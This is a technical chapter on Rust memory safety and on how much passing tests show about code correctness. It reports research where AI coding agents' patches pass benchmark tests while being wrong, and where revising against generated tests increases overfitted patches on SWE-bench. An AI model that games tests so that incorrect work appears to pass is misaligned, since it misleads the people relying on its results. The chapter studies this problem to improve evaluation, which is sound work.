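An index may depend on the input, so Rust's ownership rules cannot ensure that it is within bounds. Rust checks it at run time instead, and an out-of-bounds index causes a panic, which normally stops the thread with an error message. Although the program has still failed to do its job, *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) notes that stopping at once keeps an attacker from exploiting the overflow.

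Like other strict rules about program text, Rust's reject some harmless code. The vector above might have had spare room, in which case `push` would have moved nothing. In a doubly linked list, each item points to both its neighbours. This design breaks the rules because every item in the middle has two others pointing to it, and the program needs to be able to change that item.

### Unsafe blocks

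Rust's own vector type does not satisfy the compiler's rules either. It manages a block of memory that is only partly filled, and the compiler cannot work out that it never reads the empty part. For such cases Rust has `unsafe` blocks, which permit a few extra operations, such as following pointers whose lifetimes the compiler does not track. Here is a small example:

```rust
fn get(a: &[i32], i: usize) -> i32 {
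    unsafe { *a.get_unchecked(i) }
}
```

This function skips the bounds check, and other code can call it without writing `unsafe`. Given an array of three numbers and the index 3, it reads past the end, just as the C version does. *Safety, threadsafety*, a chapter of a guide to Rust, says that anyone who uses an unsafe operation takes on a proof obligation. Whoever writes `get` has to make sure that a bad index never reaches the unsafe block, for example by adding `assert!(i < a.len());` before it. The compiler accepts the function with or without that line.

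### What RustBelt proved

Whether Rust's rules guarantee memory safety is a mathematical question, and unsafe code makes it harder to answer. The progress-and-preservation argument from the previous section covers only code that follows the typing rules throughout. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines each type by the behaviour it requires, so that unsafe code can meet the requirement even where the typing rules reject it.

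Write ⊢ e : T for "the typing rules give e the type T", and ⊨ e : T for "e behaves as safe code of type T should". Jung and colleagues proved two general results with the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof:

- If ⊢ e : T, then ⊨ e : T.
- If ⊨ e : T and e is a complete program, then no run of e has undefined behaviour.

The first result does not apply to a library that contains unsafe code, so someone has to prove by hand that the library behaves as its types specify. The researchers did this for versions of several widely used components, including `Mutex` and the function that starts a new thread. A well-typed program is safe if all its unsafe code is in libraries with such proofs.

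The theorem is about λRust, a smaller language that the researchers designed to capture ownership, borrowing and lifetimes. It leaves out traits, which Rust programmers use to state what operations a type supports, and it simplifies how threads see each other's changes to memory. Later work modelled memory more realistically, but the proof still left out traits when *Safe Systems Programming in Rust* appeared, and traits had already been a source of subtle safety bugs. The proof also does not cover the real Rust compiler, which could contain mistakes. Studying λRust did, however, lead the researchers to a previously unknown safety bug in Rust itself.

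### Fewer vulnerabilities, and different ones

Google (2024) reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities over six years as developers moved new work to memory-safe languages. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share had dropped below 20% for the first time, which means more than 80% of the vulnerabilities had other causes.

Vander Stoep also compared the languages directly. The team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The comparison is rough because the Rust figure rests on a single case and people have had longer to find flaws in the older code, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

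The one flaw was a buffer overflow in a library for reading images. The team fixed it before release, and Android's memory allocator would have turned the overflow into a crash anyway. About 4% of Android's Rust, or around 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as C, they would contain around 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe code has fewer than that because reviewers look at it more closely and most of Rust's checks still apply inside an unsafe block.

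Other Rust projects have had more memory-safety problems. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* attributes at least 230 of the more than 900 entries in RustSec, a public database of security advisories, to memory-safety bugs in unsafe code. It also cites a study in which every memory-safety vulnerability examined required unsafe code to run. *RustMizan* (2026), a set of vulnerable Rust programs for testing analysis tools, cites studies from 2020 to 2023 in which memory and concurrency problems together made up almost two-thirds of reported issues. These counts cover different periods and kinds of problem, so they do not give a single rate, but they show that using Rust is not enough to make a program memory-safe if it or its libraries contain unsafe code.

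### What safe Rust still allows

A program with no unsafe code can still panic, leak memory or deadlock. It can leak memory when, for instance, two reference-counted objects point to each other, so neither count reaches zero. It can deadlock when two threads each hold a lock that the other is waiting for.

It can also return a wrong answer. Rust's addition panics on overflow in the builds that programmers use for debugging, but in release builds it silently wraps around to a negative number. Unlike in C, that result is well defined, though it is rarely what anyone wanted. And the faulty `dedupe` from the first section is easy to write in safe Rust:

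```rust
fn dedupe(mut xs: Vec<i32>) -> Vec<i32> {
    xs.sort();
    xs.dedup();
    xs
}
```

The function owns its list, stays within the list's bounds and doesn't share it with any other thread. But on `[2, 1, 2]` it returns `[1, 2]`, which is in the wrong order.

A panic alone can do a great deal of damage, as it did on 18 November 2025, when websites that relied on the internet company Cloudflare began returning error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions, which caused a query to return duplicate rows. The results went into a file that Cloudflare's servers used to tell automated visitors from people. The file normally listed about 60 features of web traffic, and the software had room for 200, but with the duplicates the file listed more than 200.

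The Rust code that loaded the file checked the limit. In Rust, an operation that may fail returns a `Result`, which holds either a value or an error, and the programmer has to deal with both possibilities. One way is to call `unwrap()`, which extracts the value or panics if there is an error. Cloudflare's code called `unwrap()` on an error, and the panic caused the servers to answer requests with error messages. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble started.

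A C program that copied the same file into a fixed-size buffer without checking its size could have overwritten other data, which an attacker might have been able to exploit. The panic prevented this, as memory safety guarantees, but visitors still couldn't reach the websites. Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's proxy saw no error pages, but that version gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites with rules against bots would have blocked many real people.

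### Translating C into Rust

Because Rust prevents so many vulnerabilities, researchers have used AI models to translate existing C programs into it. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) used four models to translate the 176 functions in five C projects. It sent compiler errors back to the model for another attempt, and it also had the model retranslate code that contained unsafe blocks.

The study compared the C and Rust versions of a function using symbolic execution, which runs code on symbols instead of particular inputs and records each output as a formula. It counted an output as equivalent if the C and Rust formulas matched.

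| Model | C functions with compilable Rust | Share of Rust code that was unsafe | Outputs equivalent to the C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8% | 13% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.0% | 21% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.5% | 31% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.3% | 59% | 80% |

The last column counts output values, and one function may have several. For GPT-4o, 237 of 328 matched. In the two projects where Bai and Palit checked the reported differences by hand, between 11% and 15% were false alarms. A match does not prove equivalence, because the symbolic runs had time limits and did not reach every instruction.

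Many of the real differences were small. One C function sets the block size of a parser whenever it receives a valid parser:

```c
if (p) p->blk_size = size;
```

GPT-4o turned the test for a valid pointer into a test of the old block size:

```rust
if p.blk_size != 0 {
    p.blk_size = size;
}
```

This code is safe Rust and compiles, but a block size that starts at 0 can never change. The original tests for the two hand-checked projects would have caught only one of the bugs that the symbolic comparison found in them. This kind of comparison is a form of differential testing, which a later section covers along with a re-test of eleven C-to-Rust translators.

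Those models are now old, and newer systems can translate whole programs. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents to translate six interpreters (programs that run other programs) of 6,000 to 23,000 lines each. Every translation passed all the tests the agents had been given, and between 62% and 92% of the tests the agents never saw.

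The researchers also put 20 known vulnerabilities back into one of the C programs before translating it. The Rust version eliminated memory-related vulnerabilities such as buffer overflows and use-after-free errors. It was therefore more secure than the original, although it did not always behave the same way.

### Sanitizers check only what runs

Most C code will not be rewritten in Rust soon, and programmers check it for memory errors with sanitizers, tools that monitor a program as it runs. AddressSanitizer, which comes with the main C compilers, surrounds each object with a forbidden zone and checks reads and writes against a record of the memory in use. ThreadSanitizer checks for data races. Valgrind runs checks similar to AddressSanitizer's on programs that are already compiled.

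A sanitizer can report only what happens during a run. If the tests for the C function `get` call it only with the indexes 0, 1 and 2, AddressSanitizer reports nothing. It reports the out-of-bounds read only if a test calls `get(3)`, and it may miss an index so large that the read skips the forbidden zone and lands inside another object. Rust's bounds check also acts at run time, but it stays in the finished program, whereas developers usually leave sanitizers out of released software because they slow it down. An out-of-bounds index that was never tested will cause a panic in safe Rust and may silently corrupt data in C. Unsafe Rust needs the same kind of testing as C. The tool Miri runs Rust code and checks it against the language's memory rules, one execution at a time.

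Sanitizers are convenient because they need no expected output. No correct program should read freed memory, whatever it is supposed to compute, so a sanitizer can check a run on any valid input, including an automatically generated one.

*Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) used this idea before language models wrote patches. Repair tools at the time made small changes to a faulty program until it passed its tests, and many of the patches were overfitted, meaning that they passed the tests without fixing the bug. The paper's system, Opad, created hundreds or thousands of new inputs for each bug by altering existing ones, a method called fuzzing. It then looked for crashes and used Valgrind to look for memory errors and leaks. Opad rejected a patch if any input that caused no such problem in the unpatched program caused one in the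 patched program. For inputs that already caused memory errors or leaks, it also counted an increase as a failure.

Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches, or 75%. Crashes on the new inputs were enough to reject 276 of them. But 248 of the 321 were attempts to fix a single bug in libtiff, an image library, mostly because the researchers let one repair tool keep proposing patches as long as Opad rejected them. Excluding that bug, Opad rejected 73 of 179, or 41%. Opad also rejected three correct patches. One of these let the program run further than before, to an outdated check that stopped it.

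Rejecting bad patches also did little to increase the number of correct repairs. Wu and colleagues report that adding Opad to a repair tool called SPR led to only one more, for a total of 12. Crash and memory checks are an easy way to discard some wrong programs, but Opad still accepted 106 overfitted patches. For one bug, the researchers judged that 2,310 of the 5,967 new inputs were relevant to the fault and might have exposed more bad patches if Opad had had the correct outputs for comparison.

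## What passing a set of tests shows

Opad could detect crashes and memory errors but not wrong answers. An ordinary test can also detect a wrong answer, but only if someone has supplied the correct answer to compare it with.

### The parts of a test

This was the first test of `dedupe`:

```python
assert dedupe([1, 1, 2]) == [1, 2]
```

The test `assert dedupe([1, 1, 2]) == [1, 2]` has an input, the list `[1, 1, 2]`; an execution, in which Python runs `dedupe` on that list; and a test oracle, the comparison with `[1, 2]`. A pass covers only that input, and the result carries over to another list only if the function treats both in the same way. It shows that the execution finished and returned a value once, on one computer, with one version of Python. It also shows that the output satisfied the oracle, which may be less strict than the specification. For example, `assert len(dedupe([2, 1,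 2])) == 2` passes when `dedupe` returns `[1, 2]`, because it checks the number of elements and ignores their order.

Some benchmark tests accept incorrect code. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reproduces an MBPP problem that requires a function to return all the words in a sentence that have at least four letters. The tests convert both the result and the expected answer to sets before comparing them, so a function that returned each of those words twice would pass.

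### The oracle problem

It is easy to work out what `dedupe` should return for a list of three numbers. But for many programs, such as one that plans routes for 500 deliveries, nobody knows the right output in advance, and finding it by hand would take too long. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. It limits how many tests are practical, because people cannot check the outputs for the millions of inputs a computer can generate. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, mention an exception. If one program encodes messages and another decodes them, a computer can easily check whether decoding an encoded message gives back the original.

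AI models now write many oracles, and two assertions that look the same may deserve different degrees of trust, depending on what they are based on. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies to identify what each oracle's verdict was ultimately based on. In 35 studies, it was a written description of what the program should do. In 17, it was the existing code or its tests, and in another 17, it was only what the model had learned in training.

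A test whose expected output comes from running existing code cannot reveal a bug that the code already contains. Suppose a model runs the faulty `dedupe` on `[2, 1, 2]`, gets `[1, 2]`, and uses that as the expected output. The faulty version will pass the new test, and the correct loop will fail it.

A tester can avoid this without a complete specification. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) requires only a judgement of whether a given test should pass on a given version of the program. It notes that engineers may still give different answers. For example, Python treats `True` as equal to 1, so two programmers could reasonably disagree about whether `dedupe([1, True])` should return one element or two.

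### Coverage and detection

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during testing. The body of the faulty `dedupe` is a single line, so each of its three tests gives full coverage, but all three miss the error.

A test can detect a fault only if the input makes the faulty line run, the line produces a wrong value, that value affects the output, and the oracle checks the affected part of the output. Coverage measures only whether the line ran. With `[1, 1, 2]`, the faulty line runs but gives the correct result, because the distinct elements are already in ascending order. With `[2, 1, 2]`, the output is wrong but has the right length, so the assertion about length still passes.

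Stroebl and colleagues give an example from a real model. A HumanEval problem asks for the positive numbers in a list, and the model CodeGen-6B wrote this:

```python
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

The call to `int` cuts off any decimal part, so 2.5 becomes 2. The benchmark's original tests contained only whole numbers, and the function passed them all. Those tests ran every line of the function. It failed a larger set of tests that included decimals.

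Low coverage is still a warning, since a test cannot find a fault in a line that never runs. Some researchers have tried to make high coverage more informative by also accounting for the oracle. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) found only seven publications on such measures. Mutation testing, which has its own section below, measures fault detection more directly by planting faults and counting how many the tests detect.

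### Tests that reproduce a bug and tests that guard existing behaviour

Suppose the faulty `dedupe` is already in use and someone reports that `[2, 1, 2]` gives `[1, 2]`. A programmer can turn the report into a reproduction test:

```python
assert dedupe([2, 1, 2]) == [2, 1]
```

This test fails before the repair and should pass afterwards. The three original tests now act as regression tests, which pass before the repair and should still pass afterwards. SWE-bench's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests have the same two roles.

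Neither the reproduction test nor the regression tests are enough alone. The patch `return xs[:-1]`, which removes the last element, passes the reproduction test because `[2, 1, 2]` becomes `[2, 1]`, but it fails at least one regression test. The unchanged code passes every regression test but still has the bug. A patch can also pass all four tests and be wrong. For example, a version that compares each element only with the first element and the one just before it returns `[3, 1, 2, 1]` unchanged, with the repeated `1` still in the list.

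A test that fails before the developers' fix and passes after it can distinguish those two versions, but it may still be poor at judging other patches. Wu and colleagues describe a benchmark, SWEPatchTest, that also runs generated tests on a large pool of alternative patches. In the best configuration, the tests distinguished the original code from the developers' fix on 59% of 619 tasks. The share fell to 9% when the tests also had to classify every sampled patch correctly, as determined by the source benchmarks' own tests.

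Regression tests that a tool generates from a buggy program may pass only if the bug remains. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a repair tool used extra tests of this kind. The tests reduced new damage in 16 of 19 relevant cases. Incomplete fixes became more complete in two cases and less complete in two others, so the tests were much better at protecting old behaviour than at completing the repair.

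### What a run of passes says about the failure rate

Under the right conditions, passing tests do put a limit on how often a program fails. Let θ be the fraction of inputs in real use on which the program gives a wrong result. If testers draw n inputs independently from real use, the chance that the program passes all n tests is

(1 − θ)ⁿ.

A program with failure rate θ has a 5% chance of passing all n tests when θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A program with a higher failure rate would have a smaller chance, so after n passes testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this limit. For large n, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

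If a program passes three randomly chosen tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still 63%, so three such tests would show very little about `dedupe`. The limit falls to about 3% after 100 passes and about 0.1% after 3,000. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that it takes about 4.6 million passes to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million runs.

The calculation depends on how the testers choose the inputs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the usual assumptions that inputs are drawn at random from an operational profile (the pattern of real use) and that the outcome of one test does not affect the outcome of another. The program must also be settled before the testers draw the inputs, because the formula doesn't account for choosing a program based on its test results.

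#### Hand-picked tests

A programmer made up the three original tests of `dedupe`, so they do not come from real use. If real inputs were lists of three different numbers in random order, the faulty version would fail on five out of six of them, or 83%, well above the supposed limit of 63%. Three random lists of this kind would have exposed the error with a probability of 215/216.

Hand-picked tests can still be good at finding bugs. Programmers test the empty list because programs often mishandle it, even if it rarely comes up in use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call this debug testing and contrast it with operational testing, which uses inputs that follow the pattern of real use. They found cases in which each method leads to a more reliable program than the other. Debug testing can waste effort on bugs that users almost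 never meet, but operational testing may need a very long time to reach a rare but catastrophic bug. Of the two, only operational testing gives an estimate of how reliable the program is.

Choosing tests carefully does not make up for running only a few. Hamlet and Taylor studied a method that divides the possible inputs into classes, such as one for each feature in the specification, and tests each class. In most of their simulations, it was only slightly better at finding failures than the same number of random tests, but it did much better when some classes isolated the places where the program was likely to fail. They estimated that one successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 runs.

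#### Code revised until it passes

A version of `dedupe` could store the three test inputs with their expected outputs and return the empty list for anything else. It would pass all three tests and be wrong on almost every other input. If it stored the inputs and expected outputs of a million random tests instead, the formula would put its failure rate below 0.0003%.

Selecting programs by their test results can make them look more reliable than they are, even without any cheating. Suppose a model writes 1,000 different programs, each of which fails on 5% of inputs, and a computer tests each one on 100 random inputs. The chance that a program passes all its tests is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so around six programs should pass. Someone who saw only those six would conclude that each fails on at most 3% of inputs, when each still fails on 5%.

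Revising code until it passes a set of tests is also a form of selection. Hamlet and Taylor argue that once a programmer has fixed the faults that a set of tests exposed, there is no reason to think those tests have any further significance. Wu and colleagues report some evidence from an experiment with coding agents on 449 tasks. At first, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed a set of generated tests, and 50 of these failed hidden tests. After the agent revised its work using the generated tests, 251 patches passed them, and 64 of these failed the hidden tests. Revision therefore produced eight more patches that passed both sets, but also 14 more that passed only the generated tests. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern. The experiment used old models and one repair procedure, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents.

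The remedy is to judge the finished program with tests that had no part in its development. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar condition. It uses the same formula to put an upper limit on the share of deliberately altered programs that a test would miss, but it states that limit only for a test that stays fixed while the altered programs are drawn.

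### How likely a passing program is to be correct

The failure rate measures how often a program goes wrong, but when a model's program has passed its tests, people usually want to know whether it is correct. The answer depends on the model and the task as well as on the tests.

Let p be the share of the model's programs for a task that are correct. Let f be the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect programs that pass. If every correct program passes, then a fraction p of all the programs are correct and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)f are incorrect and pass. The chance that a passing program is correct is therefore

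p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If f = 0.2, the tests reject four out of five incorrect programs. Suppose the model writes 1,000 programs and gets half of them right. All 500 correct programs pass, along with 100 of the 500 incorrect ones, so a passing program is correct 83% of the time. On a harder task, where the model gets only 5% of its programs right, 50 correct programs pass along with 190 of the 950 incorrect ones. A passing program is then correct only 21% of the time, even though f is unchanged. To bring this back to 83%, the tests would have to reject about 99% of incorrect programs.

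Mohsin and colleagues trained an agent to write tests for repairs to SWE-bench tasks. After training, its tests rejected 87.4% of the incorrect repairs in a fixed collection, but only 41.7% of the repairs they accepted were correct, because incorrect repairs outnumbered correct ones. The researchers used the benchmark's own tests to decide which repairs were correct, so the true figure could be somewhat different.

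The formula leaves out false rejections. If only a fraction c of correct programs pass the tests, cp replaces p in both places where p stands alone, and a pass is weaker evidence. The false acceptance rate can also vary with the task, since some mistakes are harder to detect than others.

### Why more attempts do not remove the limit

A common way to get better results from a model is resampling, which means having it write new programs until one passes the tests. The formula above also gives the highest accuracy this method can reach on a task.

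On each attempt, the program is correct and passes with probability p, and is incorrect but passes with probability (1 − p)f. Otherwise the tests reject it and the model tries again. A rejection doesn't change the probabilities for the next attempt, so a program that passes is correct with probability p/(p + (1 − p)f), however many attempts came before it. The table shows the results for the harder task, where p = 0.05 and f = 0.2.

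| Maximum attempts | Returns a correct program | Returns an incorrect program | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 19.0% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 15.6% | 59.1% | 25.4% |
| 10 | 19.5% | 74.1% | 6.4% |
| No limit | 20.8% | 79.2% | 0% |

A stronger model that solved the task 25% of the time would do better with a single attempt than this model with any number.

Stroebl and colleagues looked for this limit in practice. They had models of varying ability write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and filtered the programs with the benchmark's original tests. They then checked the ones that passed against the much larger set of tests in HumanEval+. Programs by weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests but fail the larger set. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Much of the gap came from problems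 with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 problems in one analysis, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct.

The paper also includes a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 87% of its attempts at easy problems and 13% of its attempts at hard ones. Easy problems made up 58% of the total, and the tests accepted a quarter of incorrect programs. A single attempt is therefore correct 56% of the time. Applying the formula to the easy and hard problems separately gives an upper limit of 72% for resampling. Resampling improves accuracy, but most of the programs it returns for hard problems are wrong.

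Extra attempts can even do harm if a wrong program is worse than no program. The model solves most easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where a program that passes is less likely to be correct. When Stroebl and colleagues counted the harm of a wrong program as four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free. The right ratio depends on how people use the code, and all these models are now old. The upper limit follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any model whose p is below 1 and whose tests accept some wrong programs.

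Better tests raise the limit by lowering f, and if f is zero, as it should be for a sound proof checker, there is no limit. If a checker gives a score instead of a pass or fail, its user can also demand a higher score. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the accuracy of resampling then depends on the checker's ROC curve, which shows how the shares of correct and incorrect answers it accepts change with the required score.

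An agent that makes several attempts at a repair can select a wrong one even when another is correct. In tests by Mohsin and colleagues, the trained agent made eight attempts at each issue and produced at least one correct repair for 60.7% of the issues, but it selected a correct repair for only 50.5%.

### When the verdict itself is unreliable

All of these calculations assume that a reported pass means the program ran and met the oracle's condition. Whether this assumption holds also depends on the software and computers that run the tests.

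A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others, although the code has not changed. The result may depend on the order in which threads run, the speed of a network, the time of day, or data that an earlier test left behind. The fault may be in the test or in the program, as with the data race in the previous section.

Flaky tests can make correct programs fail and let incorrect ones pass. If a project has 1,000 tests and each fails at random once in 1,000 runs, a correct program will fail at least one of them about 63% of the time. Developers often rerun failed tests, but this also gives incorrect programs more chances to pass. An incorrect program that passes a flaky test 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. A flaky test can also end up in a benchmark if it fails before the developers' fix and passes after it for reasons unrelated to the bug.

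When tests have time limits, the results depend on the speed of the computer. Stroebl and colleagues allowed each program one second per test or four times as long as the reference solution took, whichever was longer. One program that passed HumanEval's original tests failed the larger set because it was too slow on large inputs. A program that runs close to the limit could pass on a fast computer and fail on a busy one.

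Some tests never run. A testing tool may skip a test because a software package is missing and still report no failures. Python's `-O` option removes every `assert` statement before running a program. If someone ran the three `dedupe` tests as an ordinary script with this option, any version of the function would appear to pass, including one that returned nothing.

The program under test can also interfere with the testing. Wu and colleagues describe early repair experiments on PHP in which the patched interpreter helped run its own tests. A patch could therefore change the test results without fixing the bug.

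Finally, benchmarks usually use a script to read results from the testing tool's log, and the script can misread it, as the UTBoost study in the next section found for SWE-bench. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the full log and the name and outcome of every test, so that others can tell a test that passed from one that the tool skipped or the script misread.

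## How often code that passes its tests is wrong

Before language models wrote code, researchers were already asking how many passing patches are wrong, and in 2015 two groups examined patches from early repair tools. Zichao Qi and colleagues re-ran patches that the tools had reported as successes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) summarizes their results, saying that most of the plausible (test-passing) patches were equivalent to a single edit that deleted the functionality concerned. Deleting code that crashes can make a test for the crash pass, as long as no other test needs that code.

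Edward Smith and colleagues gave repair tools one set of tests and judged the patches with a second, separately developed set. Wu and colleagues report that tools given stronger tests did better on the second set. Smith's group also found overfitted patches written by novice human programmers. Repair researchers have often inspected patches by hand before counting them as correct, whereas AI researchers often rely on the tests alone. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes this difference as a misalignment between the two fields.

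In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues used EvalPlus to study this question in code written by language models. They asked a model for extra inputs to short programming problems, then altered those inputs to make many more, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list. They discarded inputs that broke a problem's stated conditions and took the expected outputs from a reference solution. For HumanEval, this produced HumanEval+, the larger set of tests that caught the faulty `get_positive` in the previous section. Whole repositories are harder to test this way because the code depends on other files, outside packages and stored data.

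### PatchDiff

Wang and colleagues studied three coding systems on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. CodeStory passed 311, Learn-by-Interact 301 and OpenHands 265, for a total of 877 plausible patches.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so a patch can break something that another file tests and still count as a success. Wang and colleagues first ran every test file in each project. They excluded flaky tests and tests of formatting, and counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the reference patch passed. By this measure, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) were wrong. One changed how the web framework Django encodes session data, so Django's existing decoding function could no longer read it.

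The researchers built a tool called PatchDiff to look for errors that the developers' tests miss. It traces which functions the existing tests call on their way to the changed code, and selects up to ten. For each function, it gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts the model to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It then runs each test 20 times with each patch, and counts only tests that pass every time with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

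PatchDiff found such a test for 260 patches, or 29.6%. Of these, 215 had passed all the developers' tests.

A patch that differs from the reference patch is not necessarily wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand, using the issue, the code and the test results. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 resolved the issue but broke something else, and 6 resolved it for only some inputs. Another 3 made unnecessary changes that altered the program's behaviour, and 2 contained plain mistakes, such as trying to catch an undefined exception. One patch that broke something else was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy failed to create the point (1, 2) and wrongly reported imaginary coordinates. In that mode, `im`, the function that extracts a number's imaginary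 part, always returned something that Python treats as true, so the check for imaginary coordinates always raised an error. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever automatic evaluation was off, which also let through coordinates that really were imaginary. The reference patch kept the check but explicitly tested whether the imaginary part was zero.

Both patches allow the point (1, 2). PatchDiff's test tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate, which only the reference patch rejects.

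One of the undecided cases involves a report that the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures because part of each figure, its canvas, cannot be stored in a file. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas empty when the program loads the figure again, a common way to handle such a problem. With the reference patch, the canvas is available after loading. The report does not specify which behaviour users need.

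### How 77 inspected patches become six points

The study's headline estimate is that weak checking inflates the three systems' scores by about six percentage points. The calculation assumes that the 77 inspected patches are typical of all 260. The share of wrong patches in the sample was 22/77, so about 74 of the 260 should be wrong. To these the researchers add 23 patches that failed the developers' wider tests but that PatchDiff had not flagged:

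(22/77) × 260 + 23 ≈ 97.

Those 97 patches are about 11% of the 877 plausible ones. The three systems made 1,500 attempts in total, so 97 is about 6.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues give 6.4 points in the body of the paper and 6.2 in the abstract.

The researchers put the margin of sampling error for a sample of this size at 9.4 percentage points, which would make the inflation about 5 to 8 points.

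The undecided patches matter much more, because the estimate counts all 51 as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 269 wrong patches, or 31% of those that passed, and an inflation of 18 points. The data don't show where in this range the true figure lies, partly because it depends on what counts as the specification. Six points is a reasonable figure if the issue text is the whole specification, since a patch that does something the text leaves open is then correct. If the specification also includes what the developers wanted but did not write down, some of the 51 are wrong and six points is too low.

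Patches that PatchDiff did not flag could also be wrong. It flagged only 45 of the 68 patches that failed the developers' wider tests, missing a third of them. A more cautious count, without extrapolation, includes only those 68 patches and the 11 that passed the wider tests but were found to be wrong on inspection. These 79 patches are 9% of the total and account for 5.3 points of the scores. There is therefore a strong case that the scores are somewhat inflated, but the amount is uncertain.

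### UTBoost

A test can be weak because its author thought of only one situation. An issue in the charting library seaborn was a request to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The developers' test removed the x and y values from the same rows. An IBM agent wrote a patch that passed this test, but it dropped missing x values and missing y values separately, then raised an error if the numbers remaining differed. If one of seven x values is missing and no y values are, six x values and seven y values remain, so the patch raises an error on input it was supposed to handle.

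Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found this case with a test that GPT-4o had written. Their system prompts the model to identify where in a project new tests belong and then to write them. If the reference patch and an agent's patch give different results, two of the researchers check the tests and patches to decide whether the original tests were inadequate. Using the model cost about $1.60 per task.

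The researchers applied this to patches from the public leaderboards of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, an overlapping set of 300 tasks. They found inadequate tests in 26 Verified tasks and 23 Lite tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for the 26 Verified tasks, and the strengthened test suites rejected 92 of them, about 16%. For the 23 Lite tasks, the strengthened suites rejected 170 of 599 passing patches, about 28%. These percentages apply only to tasks where the researchers found inadequate tests, so the rate over all tasks would be lower unless many errors in the other tasks went undetected.

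Yu and colleagues also repaired the scripts that read test results from the log. Django sometimes prints a test's name on one line and its description on the next, followed by "ok". The original script recorded one such description, "Regression for #9362", as the test's name. Correcting these errors changed the recorded test lists for more than half the tasks in each set. It also turned 79 passes on Verified and 64 on Lite into failures, without any new tests. Both kinds of correction together identified 169 wrong patches on Verified and 176 on Lite, less than the sum of their separate counts because some patches failed for both reasons.

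The corrections changed 11 of the 45 positions on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on Lite. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. The corrections disqualified seven of the Amazon agent's patches and three of devlo's, which left both at 53.6%.

The leading agents therefore lost 1.4 and 0.6 points, much less than the six that Wang and colleagues estimated for other systems. The methods differ enough to explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues used PatchDiff, which generated tests aimed at each individual patch, and extrapolated from a sample, whereas Yu and colleagues removed only patches that a particular test had caught. Yu and colleagues also needed a passing patch to compare with the reference, so they could not examine tasks that no agent had resolved.

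### Passing tests that a model wrote

An agent working on a new issue usually has no developer's test for it and has to write its own. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), the source of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures in the previous section, measures how well such tests can replace the developers' hidden tests. It uses tasks from SWE-bench Verified, patches from the repair system Agentless, and tests from the generator e-Otter++. A patch counts as overfitted if it passes the generated tests but fails either the developers' new tests or the project's old ones.

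Before revision, 21.8% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the generated tests failed the hidden evaluation. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 passing patches failed it, or 33.0%. When the system could revise its code against the generated tests, the number of passing GPT-4o patches rose to 198, of which 71 failed the hidden evaluation. So 13 of the 22 additional passing patches failed it.

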